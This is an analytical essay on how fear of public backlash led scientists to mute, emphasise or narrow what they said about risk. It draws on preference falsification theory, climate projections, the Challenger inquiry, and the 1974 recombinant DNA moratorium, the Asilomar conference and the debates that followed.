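# How fear of public backlash shaped what technologists said about risk

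## Backlash, messages and beliefs about risk

Fear of public backlash has often influenced how scientists and engineers talk about the dangers of their work. The molecular biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on rules for gene splicing had this fear, and nanotechnologists, plant geneticists, virologists and AI researchers have had it since. They usually worry that laypeople will hear of a remote hazard, overreact, and press for laws or budget cuts that stop useful work. This worry often rests on what social scientists call the deficit model, the belief that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it.

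Insiders who fear a public backlash choose their words carefully, which affects what outsiders hear. It is harder to establish whether this also affects what the insiders believe, but that effect would matter more, because their own estimates of a danger guide the experiments they run and the precautions they take.

*Backlash* here means public hostility that leads to restrictive laws, lost funding, boycotts or lost trust for a technology, as when supermarkets drop a product because shoppers refuse to buy it. *Muting* means saying less about a risk in public than one believes, or leaving it out. For example, an engineer who expects one plant in fifty to leak might tell a town meeting only that leaks are unlikely. *Emphasis* means stressing a risk in public to win trust, influence rules or prompt action. A company founder might open her testimony with the worst accident her product could cause,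 hoping that legislators will let her help write the law. *Narrowing* means discussing only the risks that insiders can manage, as when a conference on a new pesticide spends three days on protective gloves and does not discuss river pollution.

The *public-private gap* is the difference between what people say about a risk in public and what they say in private or anonymously. For example, an engineer might testify that one plant in a thousand will leak but write one in fifty on an anonymous questionnaire. *Drift* is a change in insiders' own beliefs caused by their public message and not by new evidence. It would be drift if ten years of giving that testimony led the engineer to write one in a thousand on the questionnaire too, without any new evidence. Muting a risk need not involve a false statement, and a person who emphasises a risk may believe everything they say about it.

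### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran developed a general theory of the gap between what people say publicly and what they believe privately in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. He distinguishes a person's public preference, which they convey to others, from their private preference, which they would express without social pressure. He defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference", as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*.

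Kuran uses a companion term, knowledge falsification, for misrepresenting what one believes about facts, such as how dangerous something is, rather than what one wants. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied it to hazards in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), which takes many of its illustrations from Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump. An official there who endorses reports of a huge threat, while knowing of data that make the reports suspect, falsifies knowledge. If he also applauds a plan to relocate the residents while privately finding it ludicrous, he falsifies a preference.

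Fear of backlash can change what people say before anyone has protested. In *Availability Cascades*, Kuran and Sunstein describe an official who thinks a waste spill is harmless but slants her account in case the spill later comes to look harmful, which they call buying reputational insurance. Technologists who fear backlash often adjust their statements in the same way. Most of the paper's cases concern minor hazards that public pressure inflated, but the same process can hide a serious hazard, depending on which statements an audience punishes.

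When people misstate their beliefs about a risk, they can affect their own community's estimate of it in three ways. The simplest is that colleagues judge expert opinion by what they hear, so they don't count the people who stay silent. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a Love Canal resident who at first thinks that the press and her neighbours are overreacting. She can share her doubts with other sceptics, but as they go quiet she meets fewer of them and begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious to everyone else. If she then goes quiet too, the remaining sceptics have one fewer person to share their doubts with.

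Fear of backlash can also change what researchers study. If asking a question makes someone look like a crank or a traitor, few people will apply for funding to study it. The field then gathers little evidence, and its members may take that lack of evidence as a sign that there is nothing to find.

Newcomers learn the subject from the public version because it is the only version in print. Kuran and Sunstein describe this as a shift from the unthinkable to the unthought, in which people at first keep their doubts to themselves and later nobody has them.

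Kuran and Sunstein argue that people can know that others are partly feigning their views, allow for it, and still allow too little. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2021) offers some experimental support. It compared the attitudes that college students reported in private and in public on sensitive political topics, and found that the public statements carried less information and that audiences only partly corrected for the distortion. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an account of the published version for Bocconi University, gives the loss of information as 30 to 50 per cent. That figure does not carry over to expert judgments of risk, because toxicologists, unlike students discussing politics, have measurements to consult.

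Speakers may also persuade themselves. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters' beliefs about the facts shifted towards their assigned side, and they became more confident in that side. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of argument between the two sides and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Because the sides were assigned at random, prior conviction cannot explain the result. This is good evidence that an individual's beliefs can drift over the length of a debate, but it does not show whether they drift in the same way over a career.

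### A worked example

Suppose ten experts privately put the chance of some disaster at 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 30 per cent, a mean of 8.6 per cent. A newcomer who has studied the problem on her own has also arrived at 8.6 per cent. She now revises her estimate by averaging it with the mean of the estimates she hears.

| Who speaks | Public mean (%) | Newcomer's revised estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
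| All ten experts | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Only the six below 10 per cent | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Only the four at 10 per cent or above | 17.5 | about 13 |

Although every expert who speaks is telling the truth, the public mean falls to less than a third of the private mean when the four most worried experts keep quiet. The newcomer's estimate then drops by three points without their learning anything about the hazard.

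Knowing about the silence helps her only a little. If she realises that four experts are holding back and assumes that each would say 5 per cent, the highest figure she has heard, she will estimate the group's mean at 3.6 per cent. That is closer to the true mean than 2.7 per cent, but still less than half of it.

Suppose the four silent experts retire and four newcomers, who have each settled on an estimate of 5.6 per cent, replace them. The group's private mean falls from 8.6 per cent to a little under 4, although nobody has run an experiment. All ten members now hold estimates below 10 per cent, so on the original pattern none has a reason to keep quiet. An anonymous survey would find no gap between public and private estimates, so once drift is complete, the gap can no longer serve as a sign of muting.

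The figures exaggerate the effect somewhat, because high values pull up a mean, and two experts account for 50 of the 86 points here. The median falls less steeply, from 5 to 2. The original mean of 8.6 is also not necessarily right. The four worried experts could be wrong, in which case their silence would accidentally bring the public estimate closer to the truth.

### Climate scientists and undramatic predictions

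Climate science offers a comparison in which later measurements can test some of the predictions. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed studies that compared the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, with what then happened. In 2001 the panel projected an average sea level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the actual rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models had projected, while temperatures stayed within the projected range. Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists lean towards the less alarming figure, a habit they named "erring on the side of least drama".

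Some accounts attribute scientists' caution about risk partly to fear of attack. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warm and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would put out no more press releases until it had a complete story. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said in a 2009 interview that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's report. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC assessments, thought colleagues had grown more cautious after seeing industry vilify Ben Santer, lead author of the 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity.

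Shanklin describes a muted public-private gap. But his is one person's testimony, and Brysse and colleagues have no set of private estimates to compare with the published ones. They also doubt that outside pressure is the main cause, because the pattern is international and predates the worst attacks. They find something similar where no industry or voter had a stake. In the 1980s, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic. Brysse and colleagues put more weight on the ordinary values of science, such as restraint and dispassion, which lead researchers to demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. Fear of critics then reinforces this tendency.

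A large set of simplified model runs in 2005 gave a probability of nearly 5 per cent that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 8°C. The IPCC did little in its 2007 report to examine the consequences of such warming.

There are reasons to be careful with the comparison. In its first report, in 1990, the panel instead predicted more warming and sea level rise than followed. Researchers have checked only a small number of projections. Climate scientists were also not promoting a technology, so they risked losing their credibility rather than a product or a licence to continue. The study is fair evidence that expert bodies can publish figures that tend to be too low, but much weaker evidence about how much of that tendency comes from fear.

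### Telling drift from an honest change of mind

A changed message does not by itself prove distortion. Experts should change what they say when the evidence changes, and researchers who test a hazard and find it small should sound calmer afterwards. The technology may also have become safer, or the earlier statement may have been careless. Experts can also mute what they say about a risk without changing their beliefs about it.

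The physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), he reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman saw two possible reasons for that figure. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of success so that NASA would keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they had hardly been talking to their own engineers. He could not tell from the figure alone which explanation was right.

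Four checks help to separate these possibilities, and they apply just as well to a message that has grown more alarming.

Timing can help show whether evidence prompted a change in what technologists said about risk. If the reassurance came first, later experiments cannot have caused it, even if they supported it. The relevant date is when insiders learned of a result, which may be well before they published it.

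If people described a risk differently in letters, closed meetings or anonymous surveys than they did in public, that suggests they were playing it down or up for the public. Agreement is harder to interpret, because they may have been sincere throughout or may have come to believe what they said in public. Private statements can also be insincere. Kuran and Sunstein describe a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers, then plays it up to reporters, and believes neither version. In an earlier review of *Private Truths, Public Lies* for The New Republic, Sunstein raised the related objection that social influence shapes private opinions too, and that what people say in public is sometimes what they think is right on reflection.

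NASA officials held reassuring results to a lower standard than alarming ones. Engineers had designed the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets not to erode at all. When hot gas eroded a seal by a third of its radius, officials pointed to a test in which a seal failed only after it was cut one full radius deep, and claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman saw the erosion as a sign that the design had already failed. Officials also counted each safe landing as evidence of safety without counting the damage as evidence of danger. Brysse and colleagues think that demanding strong evidence for surprising claims generally protects science from fads. The practice becomes a bias when the amount of evidence demanded depends on whether the result is welcome.

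An estimate can be honest and still mislead if it covers only part of the hazard. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. This range left out any rapid change in the flow of the polar ice sheets because the authors had no model they trusted for it. Soon afterwards several scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Some of the IPCC authors have defended the omission as the best judgment available at the time, and they had stated it in the report, so other researchers could object. When insiders leave out a risk without saying so, others can notice only by comparing the insiders' agenda with what the same people worried about earlier, or with what outsiders were asking.

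## The 1974 moratorium and the Asilomar conference

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to do this with restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that cut DNA at particular points. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky ends", which cling to any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. Biologists can use these ends to splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry outside their chromosome, and then put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium copies the foreign gene along with its own each time it divides.

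The scientists who developed recombinant DNA techniques were also the first to warn about them. They spoke openly about one danger, the escape of a harmful organism from a laboratory, and said much less about others.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His group also planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* K12, the weakened laboratory strain that most early gene splicers used. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, one of his graduate students, described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), which draws on archives and interviews, reports that Pollack reminded Berg that SV40 makes human cells in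 culture look like tumour cells, and that *E. coli* lives in the human gut.

If a laboratory worker swallowed some of the engineered bacteria, the bacteria might settle in the gut, or pass the viral genes to bacteria already living there, and then spread to other people. Unlike a chemical leak, which thins out with distance, bacteria multiply. The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner later warned that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious" (quoted in Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

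Nobody could say how likely any of these steps was. K12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, and most biologists believed it could no longer survive outside them. SV40 had already reached the public by accident in some early polio vaccine, and a survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to the virus in many people who had received the vaccine. There was no sign that it had given them cancer, but the search had been limited.

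Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that Mertz said she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people". She also feared that success would be a step towards eugenics. Berg was indignant at Pollack's call, but he asked other scientists for their opinions, and that autumn he postponed the *E. coli* experiment.

Many of his colleagues had not thought about infection. Norton Zinder, a microbiologist at Rockefeller University, recalled in 1975 that most of the early gene splicers "had very little microbiological training" (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Researchers still sucked bacterial and viral cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to protect them.

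### Two letters and a moratorium

Berg helped to arrange a January 1973 meeting at the Asilomar conference centre on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists attended, and the organisers did not invite the press. The experts reviewed the known viruses and found no evidence that any caused cancer in people. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, said that he and others came away less worried. Some participants complained that colleagues were spreading fear unnecessarily, and many worried that safety equipment would take money from research. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

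The technique became much easier within months. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford found that they could join two plasmids with a single enzyme and grow the result in *E. coli*. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a yearly meeting in New Hampshire. Someone in the audience called out that scientists could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to hold a discussion of the hazards the next morning.

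After that discussion the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Their letter (Singer and Söll, 1973) warned that biologists might eventually create new kinds of virus "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", and that some of these could endanger laboratory workers and the public. It recommended that the academy set up a committee. The participants also chose to publish the letter, and *Science* printed it in September. Paul Marks, who chaired the academy's division of medical sciences, agreed that a committee was needed. He added that "unreasonably gloomy predictions" concerned him as much as the hazards did.

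Berg became the committee's chairman. By then scientists were calling him to ask for materials, often for what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found that they had not considered what might go wrong. Berg recalled that at a one-day meeting in April 1974, Zinder said that if the group had any guts, it would tell people not to do these experiments.

They did so in July. The letter from Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, usually called the Berg letter, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

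- making plasmids that would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, where those bacteria did not already have them, or that would combine resistances not found together in nature;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The letter's eleven signatories asked researchers to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria, since such DNA often contains sequences resembling those of tumour viruses. They also called for an NIH committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and accepted that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

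Boyer and Cohen signed, although the request covered the kind of work they did. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set aside polio studies that used the new method. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, stopped ongoing experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. Some researchers protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

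### Four days in February 1975

The international meeting was held at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, including 21 journalists, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The journalists had promised to file nothing until the meeting ended. The organisers had asked speakers not to dwell on the benefits of the research, and Baltimore opened by saying that the hazards mattered more for this discussion. He added that if those present could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

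On the second day a panel on plasmids presented a long and strict set of proposals. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with real epidemics, demanded a show of hands from panel members who had experience with disease-causing organisms of that kind. The members admitted they had too little. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, worried about the proposals "crystallizing into legislation". James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA and signed the Berg letter, called for ending the moratorium without imposing the panel's restrictions. Singer immediately stood up and asked what had changed in six months. Watson complained at one point that nobody could even measure the risks, and he later called himself a jackass for having signed the letter.

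Virologists were more lenient about their own field. Their panel said in a two-page report that existing rules for tumour viruses were adequate for most experiments. Lewis attached a dissent asking that nobody insert animal virus DNA until safer carriers existed. He had already raised concerns in 1971, when he told Watson that he was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients acknowledged the hazards and agreed to precautions. A day after its first report, the panel produced an amended version that was closer to Lewis's position, and eight people signed it.

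To get past the argument over how dangerous each experiment was, Brenner proposed what the scientists called biological containment, which meant using bacteria, plasmids and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. If the walls and filters failed, an escape would then do little harm. A group of specialists in bacterial viruses stayed up that night and drafted a safer design by morning.

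Participants kept arguing through the third day about which experiments belonged in which class. Three lawyers spoke that evening. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University went through negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the scientists' research. Berg recalled that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience."

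The lawyers' intervention was planned. The National Academy of Sciences' *Program, International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) lists legal liability and the Occupational Safety and Health Act among the evening's subjects. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the non-scientists present recalled having the task of telling the researchers how severely society would punish them if a "Frankenstein bug" escaped. By Fredrickson's account, the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. The predictions also gave them a reason to agree on what Brenner had proposed by noon the next day.

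The organisers spent the night writing a statement. In the morning the participants backed Brenner's proposal to let work proceed with safeguards, then quarrelled over details until lunch. One participant shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his group's text. Berg called for a final show of hands, and only four or five people voted against, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording.

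### Matching containment to risk

*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the published version, is based on the rule that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. It sets out four tiers of containment, each adding precautions to the one before.

| Tier | Expected hazard | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
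| Low | A new type of organism, but no sign that it would be more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Frog DNA in the safest available bacterium |
| Moderate | A real chance of an organism that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria and carriers | DNA from mammals or from animal viruses |
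| High | Potentially severe harm to workers or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms | New drug resistance in a virulent human pathogen |

The scheme excluded some experiments because no available laboratory could contain them safely enough. Scientists were to keep deferring work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

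The tiers contain no probabilities. The statement concedes that estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and calls its own assignments interim, open to revision upward or downward. Mammalian DNA was more likely than frog DNA to contain viruses that can infect people, so it went into a higher tier, although nobody had found such a virus in a cloned fragment. Much of the promised safety depended on weakened strains that were still in development. The authors expected these strains to reduce the danger by many orders of magnitude, but told researchers to test them rigorously before relying on them.

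### Caution and the wish to avoid outside control

Cobb, a historian of genetic engineering, writes that the participants eventually accepted rules because they feared that federal regulation would be harsher. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the scientists as performing responsibility by publicly announcing their own restraint before anyone could impose it. Both accounts fit the evening with the lawyers, but it would be wrong to conclude that the concern about safety was a pose.

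Timing is the best evidence that fear of the public did not cause the scientists' worry, which began before the public knew anything. Pollack telephoned Berg more than two years before *Science* printed the Singer–Söll letter, and Berg shelved his experiment when no legislator or newspaper was asking him to. Fear of the public had more influence later, on how the scientists handled their worry, but it led them to different views. The organisers thought written rules would prevent government intervention, while Lederberg thought they would encourage it.

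What the scientists said privately about laboratory hazards also matches what they said publicly. Berg's alarm at the telephone requests is consistent with the letter he published, and he, Baltimore and Curtiss all gave up experiments, which is harder to fake than a statement of concern. The conference tapes are less useful as evidence of private views, because the speakers knew that reporters were in the room with their own recorders.

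The organisers applied fairly equal standards to evidence of danger and evidence of safety. They gave hazards more time than benefits, but they also invited Anderson and a British colleague to present evidence that K12 seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. Critics later complained that the meeting had ignored how unlikely K12 was to become dangerous. Fredrickson replies that the plasmid panel had calculated this, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb the results. If the standards were uneven, they leaned towards caution, except in the virologists' first report on their own field.

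Drift in what the scientists said about risk is hard to find here. They ended the moratorium because they had agreed on containment, and their statement did not say that the danger had turned out to be small. Watson is the obvious candidate for drift, since he never gave Singer a good answer to her question. But he had proposed the second meeting partly to limit the delay to research, so the same impatience may explain both his signature in 1974 and his opposition in 1975.

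### What the organisers left out

Asilomar does badly on the scope check. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article that draws on the historian Susan Wright, argues that the organisers defined the issue as a technical problem and set ethics aside, which made scientists the only people qualified to solve it. That slightly overstates the case, because the programme promised a "touch on ethical issues" in the lawyers' session, and the organisers' report lists ethical and legal concerns as one of five subject areas. But the ethics in question was researchers' responsibility for accidents, and nobody had put the genetic engineering of human beings on the agenda.

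The organisers knew about this wider question. Berg had dinner with Leon Kass at Singer's house in 1970, and the two men corresponded about their conversation. Kass soon afterwards published a well-known article on the social consequences of the new biology. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that Berg spoke at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, where about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, many scientists disliked the term "genetic engineering" because they thought its unpleasant associations drew attention away from the medical benefits.

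Keeping the agenda short was reasonable. The experiments that worried Berg were already possible, while changing human genes was not, and participants who could barely agree on laboratory practices were unlikely to settle the ethics of altering humans in four days. The case for leaving out biological weapons is weaker, because recombinant DNA might have made them possible much sooner than changes to human genes.

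On 22 May 1975, Baltimore (1975) wrote on behalf of the American organisers to Fred Iklé at the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He wrote that the potential for new agents of biological warfare was "inherent" in the technology. The conference had not discussed it, he explained, because the organisers were more concerned about the effects of current research on public health. He asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covered recombinant DNA. He thought it appeared to, but wanted to know how the United States and other signatories would read it.

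An account that *Nature* published for the fiftieth anniversary gives a less flattering explanation. According to the summary in the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers knew that many participants were worried about weapons, expected the subject to provoke alarmist overreactions, and ruled it out by saying that the convention already dealt with it. If so, they narrowed the agenda because they feared how people would react, and gave a reason that they felt the need to check three months later. Baltimore's letter does not mention alarm, but it does show that the organisers considered the danger serious enough to raise privately with the government after keeping it out of a meeting that reporters attended.

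The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and according to Cobb, members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. A debate about biological weapons at the conference would probably not have stopped the programme, but it would have put the danger on the record alongside the laboratory hazards.

Outsiders noticed that the agenda was short, and Science for the People, an activist organisation whose members included bacterial geneticists, said so before the vote. In the group's *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The organisers handed out copies on the third morning but scheduled no discussion of the letter.

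Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a related objection that evening. "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments," he told the scientists. He called that a social decision, and said the same of deciding what counts as a benefit. His point holds even if the scientists had known every probability exactly, because knowledge of viruses cannot settle a disagreement like the one at the 1973 meeting. Francis Black of Yale had suggested there that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if the research helped control cancer. Watson answered that the dead could easily be people who had no part in the experiments and would get none of the fame.

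Specialists had to design the containment because nobody else knew how. But those who voted at Asilomar also decided that the research was worth resuming, and most of them wanted to do it.

### Verdicts after fifty years

Berg wavered about what he had started. By 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, had held public hearings and Congress had bills before it, and Berg would not tell a television interviewer whether he would do it again. He later took pride in the conference as evidence that scientists could take responsibility for their own work. "We bungled things," he said. "But we built some sort of edifice." Baltimore thinks "things would have been a lot worse" without the conference.

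According to the anniversary accounts, most participants did not know that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method, which eventually earned the universities and the inventors about $255 million. Berg, who had no share in the invention, was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before the conference, but he kept quiet. He expected that if the news came out, the public would see the meeting as an attempt to end the moratorium so that the owners could make money. He was concealing the owners' financial interest rather than playing down a risk, but fear of the public's reaction was the usual motive for doing that too. His silence also kept participants from considering the patent when they voted on the rules. The patent is poor evidence that greed decided the outcome, however, since Cohen, who stood to gain from it, voted against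 the statement.

Wright goes further in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*. She calls the conference an inherently political event meant to support an earlier NIH decision to rely on voluntary controls, and argues that Berg and his colleagues therefore had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. The sequence of events fits her account, since an NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. But this part of the plan was public, since the Berg letter had asked for such a committee seven months earlier.

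In *Taking responsibility*, an article in *Science*, J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) criticizes what later scientists learned from Asilomar. He argues that the meeting's legacy is its model of self-regulation, not its particular rules. Admirers praise the scientists for steering between the risks of the technology and "public reaction and overregulation", and so count the public's response among the dangers that experts have to manage. Hurlbut accepts that this approach can win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but he thinks it has bred distrust in the long run.

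The hearings in Cambridge began only sixteen months after the conference, so self-regulation did not hold off public controversy for long. That supports Hurlbut's doubts about the model, but it does not show that the closed agenda caused the distrust. A frank announcement that biologists might create new diseases would have frightened people regardless of who attended the conference. The restraint also limited research in practice. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, and until then researchers had to find or build special laboratories for experiments they had once done on an open bench.

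## How geneticists lowered their estimate of the danger, 1976 to 1982

On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research, based on the Asilomar statement. The same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether to ban the work. By 1982 the NIH had lifted most of its restrictions, and several of the scientists who had first asked for caution thought their fears had been exaggerated. New findings about *E. coli* K12 justified much of this change. But while fighting off laws they dreaded, these scientists and their allies claimed much more than the evidence supported.

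### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second strictest of the four grades in the guidelines. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed quarrelling with the university, told the press that its scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. According to Distillations, the hearing room overflowed and the argument lasted until one in the morning. In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, the historian Luis Campos recalls a protester's sign that read "No recombination without representation!" The NIH sent Maxine Singer to explain the research, but the experts mostly confused the city officials.

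Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended to about six months. It also set up a review board of residents who had no stake in the research. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) lists a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a businessman, a saleswoman and a homemaker among the board's members. Park and Thacher both belonged to Science for the People, the activist group that had criticised Asilomar. The board heard at least 75 hours of testimony, then recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some additions, such as checks for escaped organisms and health studies of the local population. Sheldon Krimsky, a member of the board, wrote that scientists who called the work free of risk often argued from analogy or evolutionary theory and had few data.

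This outcome fits badly with the deficit model. People who knew almost nothing about molecular biology at the start listened to both sides for months and then permitted the research. They also kept some of their doubts, and Krimsky's complaint about thin evidence was fair.

Many scientists saw public involvement only as a threat. Sidney Udenfriend, who sat on the NIH's advisory committee and directed a drug company's research institute, feared "brush fires" if communities had a say in biohazards. Other towns were already debating restrictions, and Berg travelled the country to head off what he called "pre-emptive strikes". The New York legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it only after furious lobbying by Norton Zinder and other biologists.

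By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. One, from Representative Richard Ottinger, provided for prison and fines of up to $50,000. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission of 11 people that would license laboratories and send inspectors. Six of the 11 had to be people who had never worked professionally in biological research, according to Sullivan's *Legislating the Laboratories* (New York Times, summer 1977).

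For a while some scientists and drug companies favoured a federal law, because one national rule could protect them from dozens of local ones. In March 1977, Singer (1977) warned a colleague about the tangle of regulations that would follow if towns set their own rules. But Kennedy's bill left towns free to impose stricter rules, and by June many of the researchers wanted to stop it.

### Why K12 was unlikely to start an epidemic

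The scientists' best argument was that the bacterium they used, K12, had become poorly suited to the human gut. As Fredrickson recounts, it came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. It had since spent fifty years in laboratory cultures, and in the gut it would have to compete with bacteria that had always lived there.

Specialists in infectious disease argued that adding one piece of foreign DNA would not enable K12, a feeble strain of gut bacteria, to cause an epidemic. To do that, a gut bacterium has to survive stomach acid, cling to the gut wall, withstand the body's defences, do damage, and leave in a fit state to infect the next person. These abilities depend on many genes working together. The added DNA might supply a toxin, but K12 would still lack most of the other abilities it needed. At a 1977 workshop, American and British scientists also described tests in which volunteers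 had taken K12. The results supported the belief that it could not establish itself in the gut.

A second route was harder to block. K12 might pass its foreign DNA to a hardier bacterium before dying in the gut. Some plasmids carry the genes they need to move between bacteria, but researchers came to rely on plasmids that can move only with help, which made a transfer much less likely but not impossible.

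Roy Curtiss, who had halted his own experiments in 1974, knew more about these questions than almost anyone. At Asilomar he proposed weakening the bacterium K12 so much that it could multiply only under special laboratory conditions, and by 1977 he was reporting success to Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH. By then he had also concluded from his two years of work on the bacterium that ordinary K12 was already harmless.

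### Three meetings behind closed doors

The NIH and its allies assembled the expert case for a lower estimate of the danger at three meetings, held in Bethesda, Maryland, in 1976, in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, and at Ascot, England, in January 1978. Susan Wright gives the fullest critical history of them in "Defusing the Controversy", a chapter of *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argues that the participants agreed only that K12 would not become an epidemic strain, and that scientists and officials then presented this agreement as evidence that the research in general was safe. She thinks they did this largely to prevent regulation.

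Much of Wright's evidence comes from what people said at Bethesda. The chairman hoped to be able to tell "the prophets of doom" that experts saw nothing to worry about. One biologist advised that "in terms of PR, you have to hit epidemics", because the public feared epidemics. Another said that convincing the public would be easy, and added, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology." Later readers know these remarks through Wright, who studied the transcript. Steven Druker, a campaigner who organised a lawsuit over genetically engineered food, repeats them from her in *Altered Genes, Twisted Truth*. Both writers chose the lines to support a case. The remarks are good evidence that some participants were thinking about publicity, but they do not show how many agreed.

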